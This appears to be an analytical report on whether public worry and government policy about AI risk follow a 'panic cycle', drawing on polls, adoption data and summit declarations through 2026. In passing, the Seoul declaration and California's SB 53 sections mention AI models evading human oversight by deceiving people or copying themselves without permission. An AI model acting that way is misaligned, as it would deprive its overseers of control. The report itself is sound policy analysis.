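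People worry less about their own jobs. In July 2023, YouGov found that 35% of American workers were concerned they might lose their job or some of their hours to AI. The share was 35% again in March 2024, 34% that August and 35% in June 2025. This is another plateau. Worry about extinction fell and recovered during the same period, so the two kinds of worry evidently don't depend much on each other.

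Opposition to data centres rose faster than either, by 12 points in four months of 2026 in the Annenberg survey. Concern about privacy, the subject of the original model, is harder to track. YouGov found in early 2026 that 83% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on personal privacy, but this is a single survey result and covers all technology, not just AI.

A broader measure of expected harm also rose and then levelled off. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, an "11% increase" (presumably 11 percentage points) since the previous April. By September the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac called little changed.

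When Quinnipiac asked people in the September poll which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. Some of the 73% who feared for human survival may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments rather than AI that escapes human control, which is a reason not to count all of them as concerned about AI safety.

### How AI ranks against other problems

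The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

A quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues. Only about 2% can therefore have both expected extinction and ranked AI that high, and the other 4% who ranked it that high must have had different reasons. So about 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these small percentages rough, but expecting extinction seems to have had surprisingly little effect on what voters considered important.

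Jain's title goes a bit far in saying that these voters "don't care". They may rank AI low because they think extinction is decades away or that no politician could prevent it. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. AP-NORC let people call any number of things important, while The Argument let them choose only two.

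AI also ranks below several other feared catastrophes. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, it came fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. It was fifth again in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August survey that let people pick up to three likely causes; 55% chose nuclear war and 16% chose AI. The two polls used different questions and lists, so the matching ranks don't prove that concern stayed the same. The Argument's figure is also a single reading, so it can't show whether salience was low all along or has fallen or risen since 2023.

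### What it would take to score attention

Claims 1b and 3 are about how much coverage AI danger gets, so scoring them requires monthly counts of articles or searches from early 2023 to the end of 2026. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, wrote for the Associated Press in October that the risk of AI evading human control had been "emerging as a more pressing concern". Quinnipiac mentioned recent warnings about rogue AI agents when it released its September poll. Also in September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* referred to a series of warnings in a single week. There was evidently a burst of alarm that month, but these remarks don't show whether it was bigger or smaller than the one in the spring of 2023.

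Anyone counting articles about AI danger would first have to choose between measuring their number and measuring their share of all AI coverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers ran 500 such articles out of 5,000 about AI in the busiest month of 2023, and 750 out of 15,000 in some month of 2026. The number would have risen by half while the share fell from 10% to 5%, so Claim 3 would fail if measured by number but pass if measured by share.

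The number of stories about AI danger is a better test of claim 3 than their share of AI coverage, because people don't see fewer frightening stories when newspapers also print more about AI stocks. The share measures whether danger has become a smaller part of AI news. It would be worth publishing both, since a defender of the cycle could otherwise say that coverage of danger grew only because all AI coverage grew.

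Article counts also depend on the search terms. In 2023 the warnings were mostly about "extinction", and by September 2026 Quinnipiac was writing about "rogue AI agents". A count of articles containing "AI" and "extinction" could fall because writers had changed their vocabulary. Counts of Google searches can fall because people stop looking up a term once they know what it means, a problem that also came up with RFID.

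### Weiss-Blatt's backlash

Weiss-Blatt has placed the peak of the AI panic at two different times. In spring 2023 she wrote in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* that "we have officially reached the height of hysteria", because of Yudkowsky's *Time* article about bombing data centers. Grady and Castro took the same article as a sign that the peak was still to come. At the end of 2024, Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt that the panic had grown further that year before it peaked and fell.

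In her account of the fall, campaigners frighten people, this fear builds support for strict laws, and those who listened regret it because the laws are vague and ignore trade-offs. Her examples, from Brussels, Sacramento and Washington, are about lawmakers and officials more than the public.

YouGov's figures on extinction support her better than her own examples do. The survey that ended on 3 December 2024, four weeks before her article, put worry 10 points below its level in April 2023. No later national reading in the table is higher than the April 2023 one, which suggests that her first date for the peak was the better one. Pew's figures don't support her, because general worry in August 2024 was only one point below its 2023 high.

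Even where worry fell, as it did about extinction, a backlash may not have been the cause. The US presidential election in November 2024 may have distracted people, but distraction isn't an obvious explanation, because worry about climate change and terrorism held steady during the pandemic while attention to them fell. Alternatively, the fear may have faded because nothing terrible had happened, as Grady and Castro would expect.

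Weiss-Blatt also thought that the panic had reached the point of practicality. By ITIF's looser threshold, that most of the public has lost its fear, this was arguably true in December 2024, when 64% of people in YouGov's survey didn't say they were concerned. But 54% didn't say so in April 2023 either, when the survey recorded its highest level of concern, so we can't use this threshold to tell when the panic is over. The public hasn't come close to meeting the stricter threshold, that the vast majority of people have lost their fear.

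Weiss-Blatt identified a real dip in concern but mistook it for the end of the cycle. Six months after her article, worry about extinction was back at its November 2023 level, and 47% of Americans expected AI to be bad for society, up from 34% in the month she wrote.

### Whether the campaigners moved on

In the cycle's last stage, campaigners move on to worrying about a newer technology. Weiss-Blatt's own account suggests that this hadn't happened by the end of 2024. She wrote that the groups warning about extinction from AI had grown to "hundreds of organizations" with $1.6 billion from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and time.

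The $1.6 billion is weaker evidence of growth than it seems. About $780 million of it is funding from Open Philanthropy, and another $674 million belongs to the Future of Life Institute, which got nearly all of that from a single cryptocurrency donation. Together they make up about nine-tenths of the total. The $1.6 billion is also a running total of money given, so it would not have fallen even if donors had begun to lose interest in 2024.

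The campaigners' demands did change. The March 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, and in 2024 a proposal called "Narrow Path" called for a 20-year one. In the panic cycle, claims get more extreme before the peak, so a defender of the theory could take this as a sign that the peak came in 2024. But campaigners may also ask for more because they have come to think the problem is harder, or because their first demand failed.

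Ortutay and Sanders report that by the autumn of 2026, leaders of companies building the most advanced AI were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Grady and Castro's cycle doesn't include a technology's makers among the people who spread the alarm. Weiss-Blatt argued in 2023 that OpenAI's talk of danger was marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. That could explain why a company would issue warnings, but it is harder to see how asking to slow down its own work would help it sell more.

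This evidence is consistent with the model's third stage, in which campaigners carry on but fewer people listen. It counts against any claim that AI had reached the fourth stage.

### The scores for claims 1 and 3

| Claim | February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Worry falls and stays down (AI in daily life) | Open: one or two points below the main peak | Fail: level with the main peak |
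| 1a. Worry falls and stays down (AI ending the human race) | Pass: six or seven points below the main peak | Fail: level with the main peak in June 2025, and probably above it in September 2026 |
| 1b. Attention falls and stays down | Unscored without monthly counts | Unscored without monthly counts |
| 3. Flare-ups stay smaller than the main peak | Unscored without monthly counts | Unscored without monthly counts |

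The scores for extinction don't depend on where the window for the main peak begins. YouGov's highest reading, 46%, came on 3 April 2023, four weeks before the window opens. If that were the peak instead of 43%, worry would be nine or ten points below it in early 2025, which is still a pass, and three points below it in June 2025, which is still a fail.

The return of worry in 2025 seems to have lasted too long to be a micropanic, which is supposed to be brief, since liberals were more worried in September 2026 than in 2023. If the return was instead the start of a new cycle about AI agents, worry about familiar uses of AI should have kept falling. Pew's question about AI in daily life is the closest thing to a test of this so far, and the concern it measures hasn't fallen.

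## Whether using AI makes people less afraid of it

The panic cycle holds that familiarity calms people. If so, users of AI should be less worried than non-users, people should grow calmer after they start using it, and national worry should fall as use spreads. So far, the evidence on users is mixed, the best experiment found no lasting effect, and national worry is as high as it was in 2023.

### Adoption and national worry

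When the polling firm Gallup first asked in 2023, 21% of American workers used AI in their jobs at least occasionally, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By August 2026, Gallup found that 53% used it at least a few times a year, including 32% who used it at least a few times a week and 16% who used it daily. In a separate series in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used AI at work fell from 58% in April 2025 to 45% that November.

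Use outside work has grown too. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, about half of them daily. 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier and more than double the share in 2023.

These figures are enough to test claim 2, that fear falls because use spreads. The share using ChatGPT was under 22% in 2023, so it had risen by more than 10 points by early 2025. The claim passes for worry about extinction at that date, because that worry had dipped, but is undecided for worry about AI in daily life, which had barely moved. By December 2026 it fails on both, because use had risen further and neither kind of worry had stayed down. The early pass is therefore weak evidence that wider use caused the dip.

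Some American evidence shows growing acceptance of AI. eWeek reports that Jason Jeffrey Jones of Stony Brook University asked more than 4,000 people the same question about AI development, with new respondents every day, and found that support grew over time. But concerns about job loss and misuse remained, and people can support a technology that worries them.

### Comparing users with non-users

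*Insights into the relationship between anxiety and attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, a survey of nursing students, found that non-users of AI scored about four points higher on an anxiety scale from 21 to 105 than users of the same age, sex and general attitude to AI. The cycle predicts this gap, but the gap is small, and nursing students are an unusual group.

Gottfried and colleagues report chatbot use among groups of Americans and the same groups' opinions on how AI will affect society over the next 20 years.

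| Group | Use chatbots | Expect a negative effect | Expect a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 14% |
| Middle income | 49% | 42% | 16% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 23% |
| Men | 50% | 36% | 22% |
| Women | 47% | 43% | 11% |

The income figures fit the cycle fairly well, because the richest group uses chatbots most and is the least negative. Asian Americans fit it too, since 70% use chatbots and only 24% expect a negative effect. But people with higher incomes may have less to fear from AI whether they use it or not. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that workers who use AI were already more likely to hold good jobs.

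Adults under 30 use chatbots most but are also the most negative about AI, which is evidence against the idea that using it reduces fear. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* adds that their excitement has fallen. Part of the age gap arises because 21% of the oldest group were unsure, compared with 8% of the youngest. Without the unsure, the gap narrows to 52% of the youngest against 44% of the oldest. On Pew's other question, about feeling more concerned than excited, the oldest adults are still the most worried, so the evidence from age is mixed.

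Comparing men and women is more informative. In 2024 men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots. That gap has since closed, yet women remain more negative about AI. More men than women still use chatbots daily (27% against 20%), which could explain some of the difference in attitude.

### Why calmer users don't prove the cause

Even if AI users were much less worried than non-users, that wouldn't show that using AI calms people, because worry can stop people from using it. Gallup asked workers why they didn't use the AI tools available to them. According to the Arizona Daily Star, 46% preferred their usual way of working, and about four in ten gave ethical opposition, privacy concerns or doubts about AI's usefulness. Gottfried and colleagues found that among all adults who don't use chatbots, the most common major reason was lack of interest, followed by worries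 about privacy and accuracy.

The gap can be misleading. For example, in a hypothetical town of 100 people, 20 use AI in 2023 and another 40 start using it by 2026.

| Year | Worried users | Worried non-users | Worried overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 44% |
| 2026 | 24 of 60 (40%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 52% |

The share of people who are worried is 30 points lower among users than among non-users in both years, but nobody in the town has become calmer. Of the 40 people who took up AI, 14 were worried beforehand and 18 afterwards, a rise of 10 points. Among the 20 original users, the number rose from 4 to 6, also 10 points. Among the 40 people who never used AI, it rose from 26 to 28, or 5 points. Worry therefore rose twice as much among people who used AI as among those who never did. The new users still ended up less worried than the non-users because they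 started out less worried.

Worry would have risen in both groups even if nobody had changed their mind. The 40 new users were more worried than the original users and less worried than those who remained non-users, so their switch alone would have raised the figures to 30% among users and 65% among non-users. To find out whether using AI makes people less worried, researchers have to follow the same individuals over time or randomly assign who uses it.

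### Following people as they start to use AI

*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed staff at a state transport department before and after a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Fewer of them worried about accuracy and privacy after the trial, as the cycle predicts, but more worried about job skills and changes to how they worked. Among staff whose view of the tool held steady or improved, the share concerned about skills rose from 20% to 43%. The study compared the same people before and after the trial, so news or events at work during that time could have caused some of the change.

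Shorter classroom trials had more favourable results. In *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023), a pilot study, teenagers felt more positive about AI after trying ChatGPT and learning how to write better requests. They were also taught about its limits, so the teaching may have mattered as much as the use. In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), Greek pupils who spent three days using a later version had low to moderate anxiety about learning to use AI but were more worried that it would replace jobs.

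*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, has the strongest design. In January and February 2023, they gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks each, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and the rest for an unrelated document editor. ChatGPT cut the time for the second task by 40% and raised its quality by 18%.

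People who got ChatGPT became both more excited and more concerned about AI's effect on their occupations. Both effects had disappeared two weeks later and were still absent after two months. At two months, this group was no less concerned than the others, even though 42% of them had used ChatGPT in their jobs during the past week, compared with 27% of the others.

This experiment could easily have missed a calming effect, though. Suppose regular use lowers a person's worry by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). Regular use differed by only 15 percentage points between the groups, so their average worry would differ by 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.075 standard deviations. With about 376 people answering the last survey, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. Noy and Zhang's result therefore rules out a very large calming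 effect but not a moderate one.

### Countries that use AI more

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In emerging economies, 80% of people used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. But concern about its risks was almost equally common, at 78% in emerging economies and 79% in advanced ones.

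Half of people in emerging economies thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, against 38% in advanced economies. Heavy use seems to go with higher hopes more than with lower fears, and people can have both hopes and fears. For this reason, *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, a study of trainee teachers, treats positive and negative views of AI as separate dimensions. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, reported in EMARKETER's *Consumer concern is drowning out AI excitement*, 80% of Americans were concerned about AI and 35% were excited, so at least 15% were both.

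The Melbourne team had also surveyed 17 of these countries in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Between the two surveys, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, and the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. Worry went up in 15 of the 17 countries.

Worry about AI did not rise less in countries where use rose more, although it should have if familiarity reduced fear. Employee use rose by 29 points in the United States and by one point in Finland, but average worry rose by about the same amount in both. Across all 17 countries, the correlation between the rise in use and the rise in average worry is about 0.06, which is close to no relationship. Average worry fell only in China, where use was already so common that it rose by just four points.

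This doesn't cleanly refute the cycle, because the two surveys questioned different people and measured employee use slightly differently. They also span the start of the panic, when Grady and Castro would expect popularity to increase fear. But the surveys show no sign that heavier use had begun to reduce worry in these countries by early 2025.

### What people learn from a chatbot

Experience with AI isn't always reassuring. Of the people Gillespie and colleagues asked about harms from AI, 43% reported seeing or experiencing some, most often loss of human contact, wrong answers or misinformation. People can also become more worried as they watch AI improve. A writer who sees a chatbot produce a decent press release in seconds learns that it can do part of their job, which may be why Noy and Zhang's volunteers became more concerned at first.

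Which fears change probably depends on what people learn from using AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day learns when it makes mistakes and which tasks it does well, but very little about whether anyone could control a far more capable system that acted on its own. Daily use could therefore correct an exaggerated fear of wrong answers and leave concern about AI safety unchanged.

*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compared 558 people by how long they had used AI. Those with at least six years' experience had less technophobia, a general fear of technology, than those with a year or less, but they were more afraid of a machine revolt. People with four or five years' experience worried more about losing jobs to AI than the newcomers did. Self-selection could also explain these differences, since anyone with six years' experience must have started using AI before ChatGPT existed and may have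 been unusually interested in it.

Combining fears into one score can hide such differences. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans about eight concerns, including robot doctors, phone scams and over-policing, and also averaged the answers into a single scale. The transport department's staff became less worried about accuracy but more worried about skills, so a scale like that might have shown no change.

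### Whether people have really accepted AI yet

A defender of the cycle can reply that trying a chatbot a few times, or using one because an employer wants it, doesn't create the kind of familiarity that calms people. Some evidence supports this. Most American workers who use AI don't use it daily, and Gallup found that support from managers was the strongest driver of widespread adoption. Half of the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that even among frequent users, most see no change in how much mental effort their work takes. Half of American adults still don't use chatbots at all, so a version of the cycle in which fear falls only after most people use AI every week hasn't been tested yet.

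The claim that worry fades once people accept AI needs a definition of acceptance that doesn't depend on being calm. Otherwise any user who still worries can be counted as not having accepted AI yet, and no evidence could count against the claim. Choosing to use AI weekly for a year would be a reasonable definition. Adults under 30 already seem to count against the claim, because about a third of adults under 50 use chatbots daily and worry among the youngest has kept rising.

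A longer experiment could decide the question. Researchers could offer a random group of non-users free access to AI and some help using it for a year, let them stop whenever they liked, and ask separately about errors, privacy, jobs and loss of control. They would have to compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, because the people who kept using AI would probably have been less afraid to begin with. They should also record what news each person saw. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* did something similar after ChatGPT's launch by linking repeated surveys of the same people to the content of news reports.

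The experiment's size would depend on how many people took up the offer. If the share of people using AI differed by only 15 percentage points between the groups, as in Noy and Zhang's follow-up, the researchers would need about 2,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that using AI lowers worry by half a standard deviation. If the difference were 60 points, they would need about 175 in each. If worry about errors fell but worry about losing control did not, familiarity could explain why people relax about chatbots, but it would give no reason to expect concern about AI safety to fade.

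## Whether governments moved on: from Bletchley to Paris and after

Claim 4 is that lawmakers' interest in restricting AI subsides along with the public's fear. In November 2023, governments met in England to discuss the catastrophes AI might cause. When they met in Paris in February 2025, they talked mainly about investing in it, and the American vice president told them he hadn't come to discuss AI safety. The claim looked plausible then. But within a year and a half, California and New York had passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI, and the vice president's administration had forced a company to withdraw its two most advanced models.

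### What governments signed at four summits

Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, focused on "frontier" AI, meaning models at least as capable as the best then available. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named loss of human control as a possible source. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, write policies that reflected them, and meet again in 2024. A minister told the UK Parliament that Britain had also launched the first AI Safety Institute, to test models, and a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

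The agenda widened in Seoul six months later, when innovation and inclusion were added as goals (The Korea Times, 2024). Yet ministers were more specific about danger than anyone had been at Bletchley. In the texts collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they named two severe risks: models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They hoped to propose thresholds before the next summit, in France, above which a model would be too risky without safeguards. Sixteen organisations, most of them AI companies, also pledged not to develop highly advanced AI if they couldn't reduce such risks.

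The governments at the Paris summit published no such thresholds. The Council of the European Union circulated their text to member states beforehand, and its title, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), gives a fair idea of its priorities. In a short passage on safety, the signatories praised the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on risks to the integrity of information.

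*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety", while the Bletchley text contains "risk" 18 times. The New Delhi text's closest reference to either is a remark that understanding "the potential security aspects" of AI remains important. It contains the word "voluntary" ten times.

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
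|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2023 | May 2024 | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Agenda | Risks from the most capable models | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Innovation, investment, access and sustainability | Access, skills, science, energy use and economic growth |
| Severe risk | Possible catastrophe, deliberate or not | Weapons, and models that evade human oversight | None described | None described |
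| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers), without China | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, including China but not the US or UK | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, UK and China |
| Promises | Shared research, risk-based policies, more summits | Proposals for risk thresholds before Paris, cooperation between safety institutes | Projects for public-interest AI, research on energy and work | Voluntary platforms, principles and guidance |

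The drop from 28 countries at Bletchley to ten leaders in Seoul was not a collapse in support, because the same ten countries and the EU had already formed a smaller group at Bletchley. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that group's agreement with leading AI companies on the importance of working together on testing. China was missing from that agreement too.

After Seoul, the number of signatories rose as the warnings disappeared. The two trends may be connected, because a text that 87 governments will sign has to suit many countries with no frontier AI company to regulate. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi also both wanted an AI industry of their own. Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, later put the number of endorsers at New Delhi at 91. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported a $200 billion boost in investment,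 and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* described the meeting as a "decisive shift" from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. Judging by these four texts alone, governments had moved on.

### The Paris summit

Bengio's team published the first full International AI Safety Report on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. About a hundred experts contributed, and thirty countries had nominated advisers. The report covered deliberate misuse, system failures, and wider effects such as lost jobs. Some of the experts thought loss of control over AI was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention. The governments in Seoul had said they looked forward to the report, but it had little visible effect on what they signed in Paris.

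President Emmanuel Macron wanted a hopeful summit. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) lists its central themes as innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and access to AI for everyone. Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reports that the French organisers hoped to attract money to Europe. Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in France and offered foreign companies the country's nuclear electricity. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, set a target of €200 billion for Europe. So the host and the EU had turned towards investment before JD Vance, the new American vice president, spoke.

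Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on 11 February (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). He said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He made four points: American AI should remain the world's standard, and other countries should buy it; excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off; AI must be free of ideological bias and never serve as a tool of censorship; and AI should create jobs for American workers, whom he said it would never replace. He also complained about European rules on online content and data protection, and about allies who were closing power stations when AI needed more electricity.

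Vance said the loudest demands for safety rules often came from companies that already dominated the market, so politicians should ask whether a rule would protect the public or the incumbents. But he didn't dismiss every danger. He accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and promised to stop adversaries from getting capabilities "that threaten all of our people". That promise got less attention than his remark about hand-wringing, but it better matches what his administration did in 2026.

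The United States and the United Kingdom then declined to sign the statement. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union had signed it. The best guide to the American reasons is Vance's speech, in which he called for international rules that encouraged AI rather than strangled it. Deseret News (2025) reported his refusal alongside his objection to content moderation. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't do enough to address the harder questions about national security. Some people suspected that Britain was simply following the Americans, which the government denied. If its stated reason was honest, Britain declined to sign because it thought the statement did too little about danger.

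Reactions depended on what people wanted from the summit. The R Street Institute, a think tank, praised Vance in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* for rejecting a "risk-averse" approach. Shivaram (2025) covered the speech for NPR in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*, and the NPR presenter said that the summits were becoming "less and less about safety". Bengio said that the summit had missed an opportunity to take the risks seriously. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency, though he runs the kind of company that Vance had told his audience to distrust.

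### Changes in California, Washington and London

Three other changes around this time made it look as though governments were calming down.

On 29 September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm before training models that cost more than $100 million, and to be able to shut them down. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security. But he also wrote that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of academics to advise on a better approach.

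The second change came from an election. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Trump had promised to do this during the campaign.

The third concerned the safety institutes. Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and wouldn't work on bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Despite its new name, the British institute kept studying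 loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human direction.

### Two readings of Paris

The first reading is that fear subsided, as the panic cycle predicts. On this reading, the leaders at Bletchley had been caught up in the panic of 2023. When no catastrophe followed, calmer people took charge of policy, and Vance said in public what many officials had come to think. The polls offer some support, because worry that AI would end the human race was six or seven points lower around the time of Paris than in November 2023.

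The second reading is that politics changed what governments were willing to say, while the public's general worry about AI in daily life barely changed. American voters had replaced the president who issued the 2023 order with one who had promised to repeal it. Britain also had a new government, which wanted AI to help the economy grow, and France wanted data centres. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model nearly as good as the best American ones, which made the race with China seem closer.

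Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* made a version of this second argument in May 2025. It noted that technology executives had gained influence in Washington and rules were disappearing, while 72% of American adults in one survey still had concerns about AI. It also contrasted Sam Altman's 2023 testimony, in which OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress for regulation, with his testimony two years later that none was needed.

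Brookings also described a cycle, one that runs nearly opposite to ITIF's. Enthusiasts praise a new technology, problems accumulate, the public demands protection, and lawmakers respond with rules. Its examples were cars, television and the internet. On this view, a backlash would follow the quiet of 2025. This cycle has the same weakness as the panic cycle, because Brookings gave no date for the backlash and picked examples that fit. But Brookings did predict the direction of change before the outcome was known.

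At the time of the Paris summit, nobody could have chosen confidently between the readings. Knowing whether worry fell before or after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 would have helped, but YouGov's extinction question has no results between November 2023 and late November 2024. Vance's speech could support either reading. A calmer official might well talk as he did, but he told the other leaders that meetings like theirs were too risk-averse, which suggests that he thought many of them were still afraid.

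The two readings differ more clearly about the period after Paris. If fear had deflated, worry should have stayed low and new restrictions should have become rarer, with at most a brief revival after a scandal. If politics had changed what governments said, places with different politics should have kept making rules, Washington should have changed its position again if its interests changed, and worry need not have kept falling.

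### California, New York and Europe after Paris

The first test came in Congress, which in the spring of 2025 was considering a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years, as Brookings reported. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Senators had several reasons, including child safety and the rights of states, so this wasn't a vote on catastrophic risk. But it's hard to imagine that margin if politicians had stopped caring about AI regulation.

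On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise the alarm. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage, and the listed causes include a model evading the control of its developer or user. This restriction therefore responds to AI safety concern itself, rather than to concern about deepfakes or lost jobs.

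SB 53 added to the regulation in force in California, since Newsom had vetoed the legislature's 2024 bill. But it is much milder than that bill. It mostly requires disclosure, and companies don't need anyone's approval to release a model. Someone who sees the Paris summit as a sign that concern was fading could therefore point out that California settled for less in 2025 than its legislature had wanted in 2024.

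In December, Trump tried to stop states from going further. According to the law firm DWT (2025), his order of 11 December was meant to help the United States win "the AI race" by overriding or penalising burdensome state laws. He had delayed an earlier draft when many in Congress, including some Republicans, objected, and the final version had new limits on the federal law it asked for (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A little over a week after the order, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act anyway. It resembles SB 53, but gives the largest developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and takes effect in January 2027.

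The European Union introduced new AI rules, then proposed delaying others. The AI Act became law in August 2024. Its first bans applied from 2 February 2025, eight days before the Paris summit opened. Obligations for general-purpose models followed that August, including a requirement that developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce "systemic" risks. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Commission presented this as a way to reduce the burden on business and allow time for technical standards. The proposal could reflect either reduced fear of AI or worry about competitiveness.

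By the end of 2025, the US federal government had become quieter about the risks of AI, while California, New York and, with some hesitation, the EU had not. Democrats run both states, so this difference is what one would expect if party politics mattered more than a general decline in fear. It also fits the polls, in which liberals became far more worried about extinction and conservatives didn't.

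### Washington's change of course in 2026

The second reading made it easy to predict that Democratic states would keep regulating. It's much harder to explain through party politics why the Trump administration joined them.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding ways to break into software. Mythos exposed tens of thousands of flaws, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Just Security reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". In May, Trump withdrew an order on the subject hours before he was due to sign it, fearing it would slow American companies in their race with China. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* adds that he was also concerned about the draft's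 longer review period.

Trump signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. He told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Trump specified that this part of the order didn't authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, saw the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition that it couldn't ignore serious national security risks.

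The policy became much less voluntary ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026).

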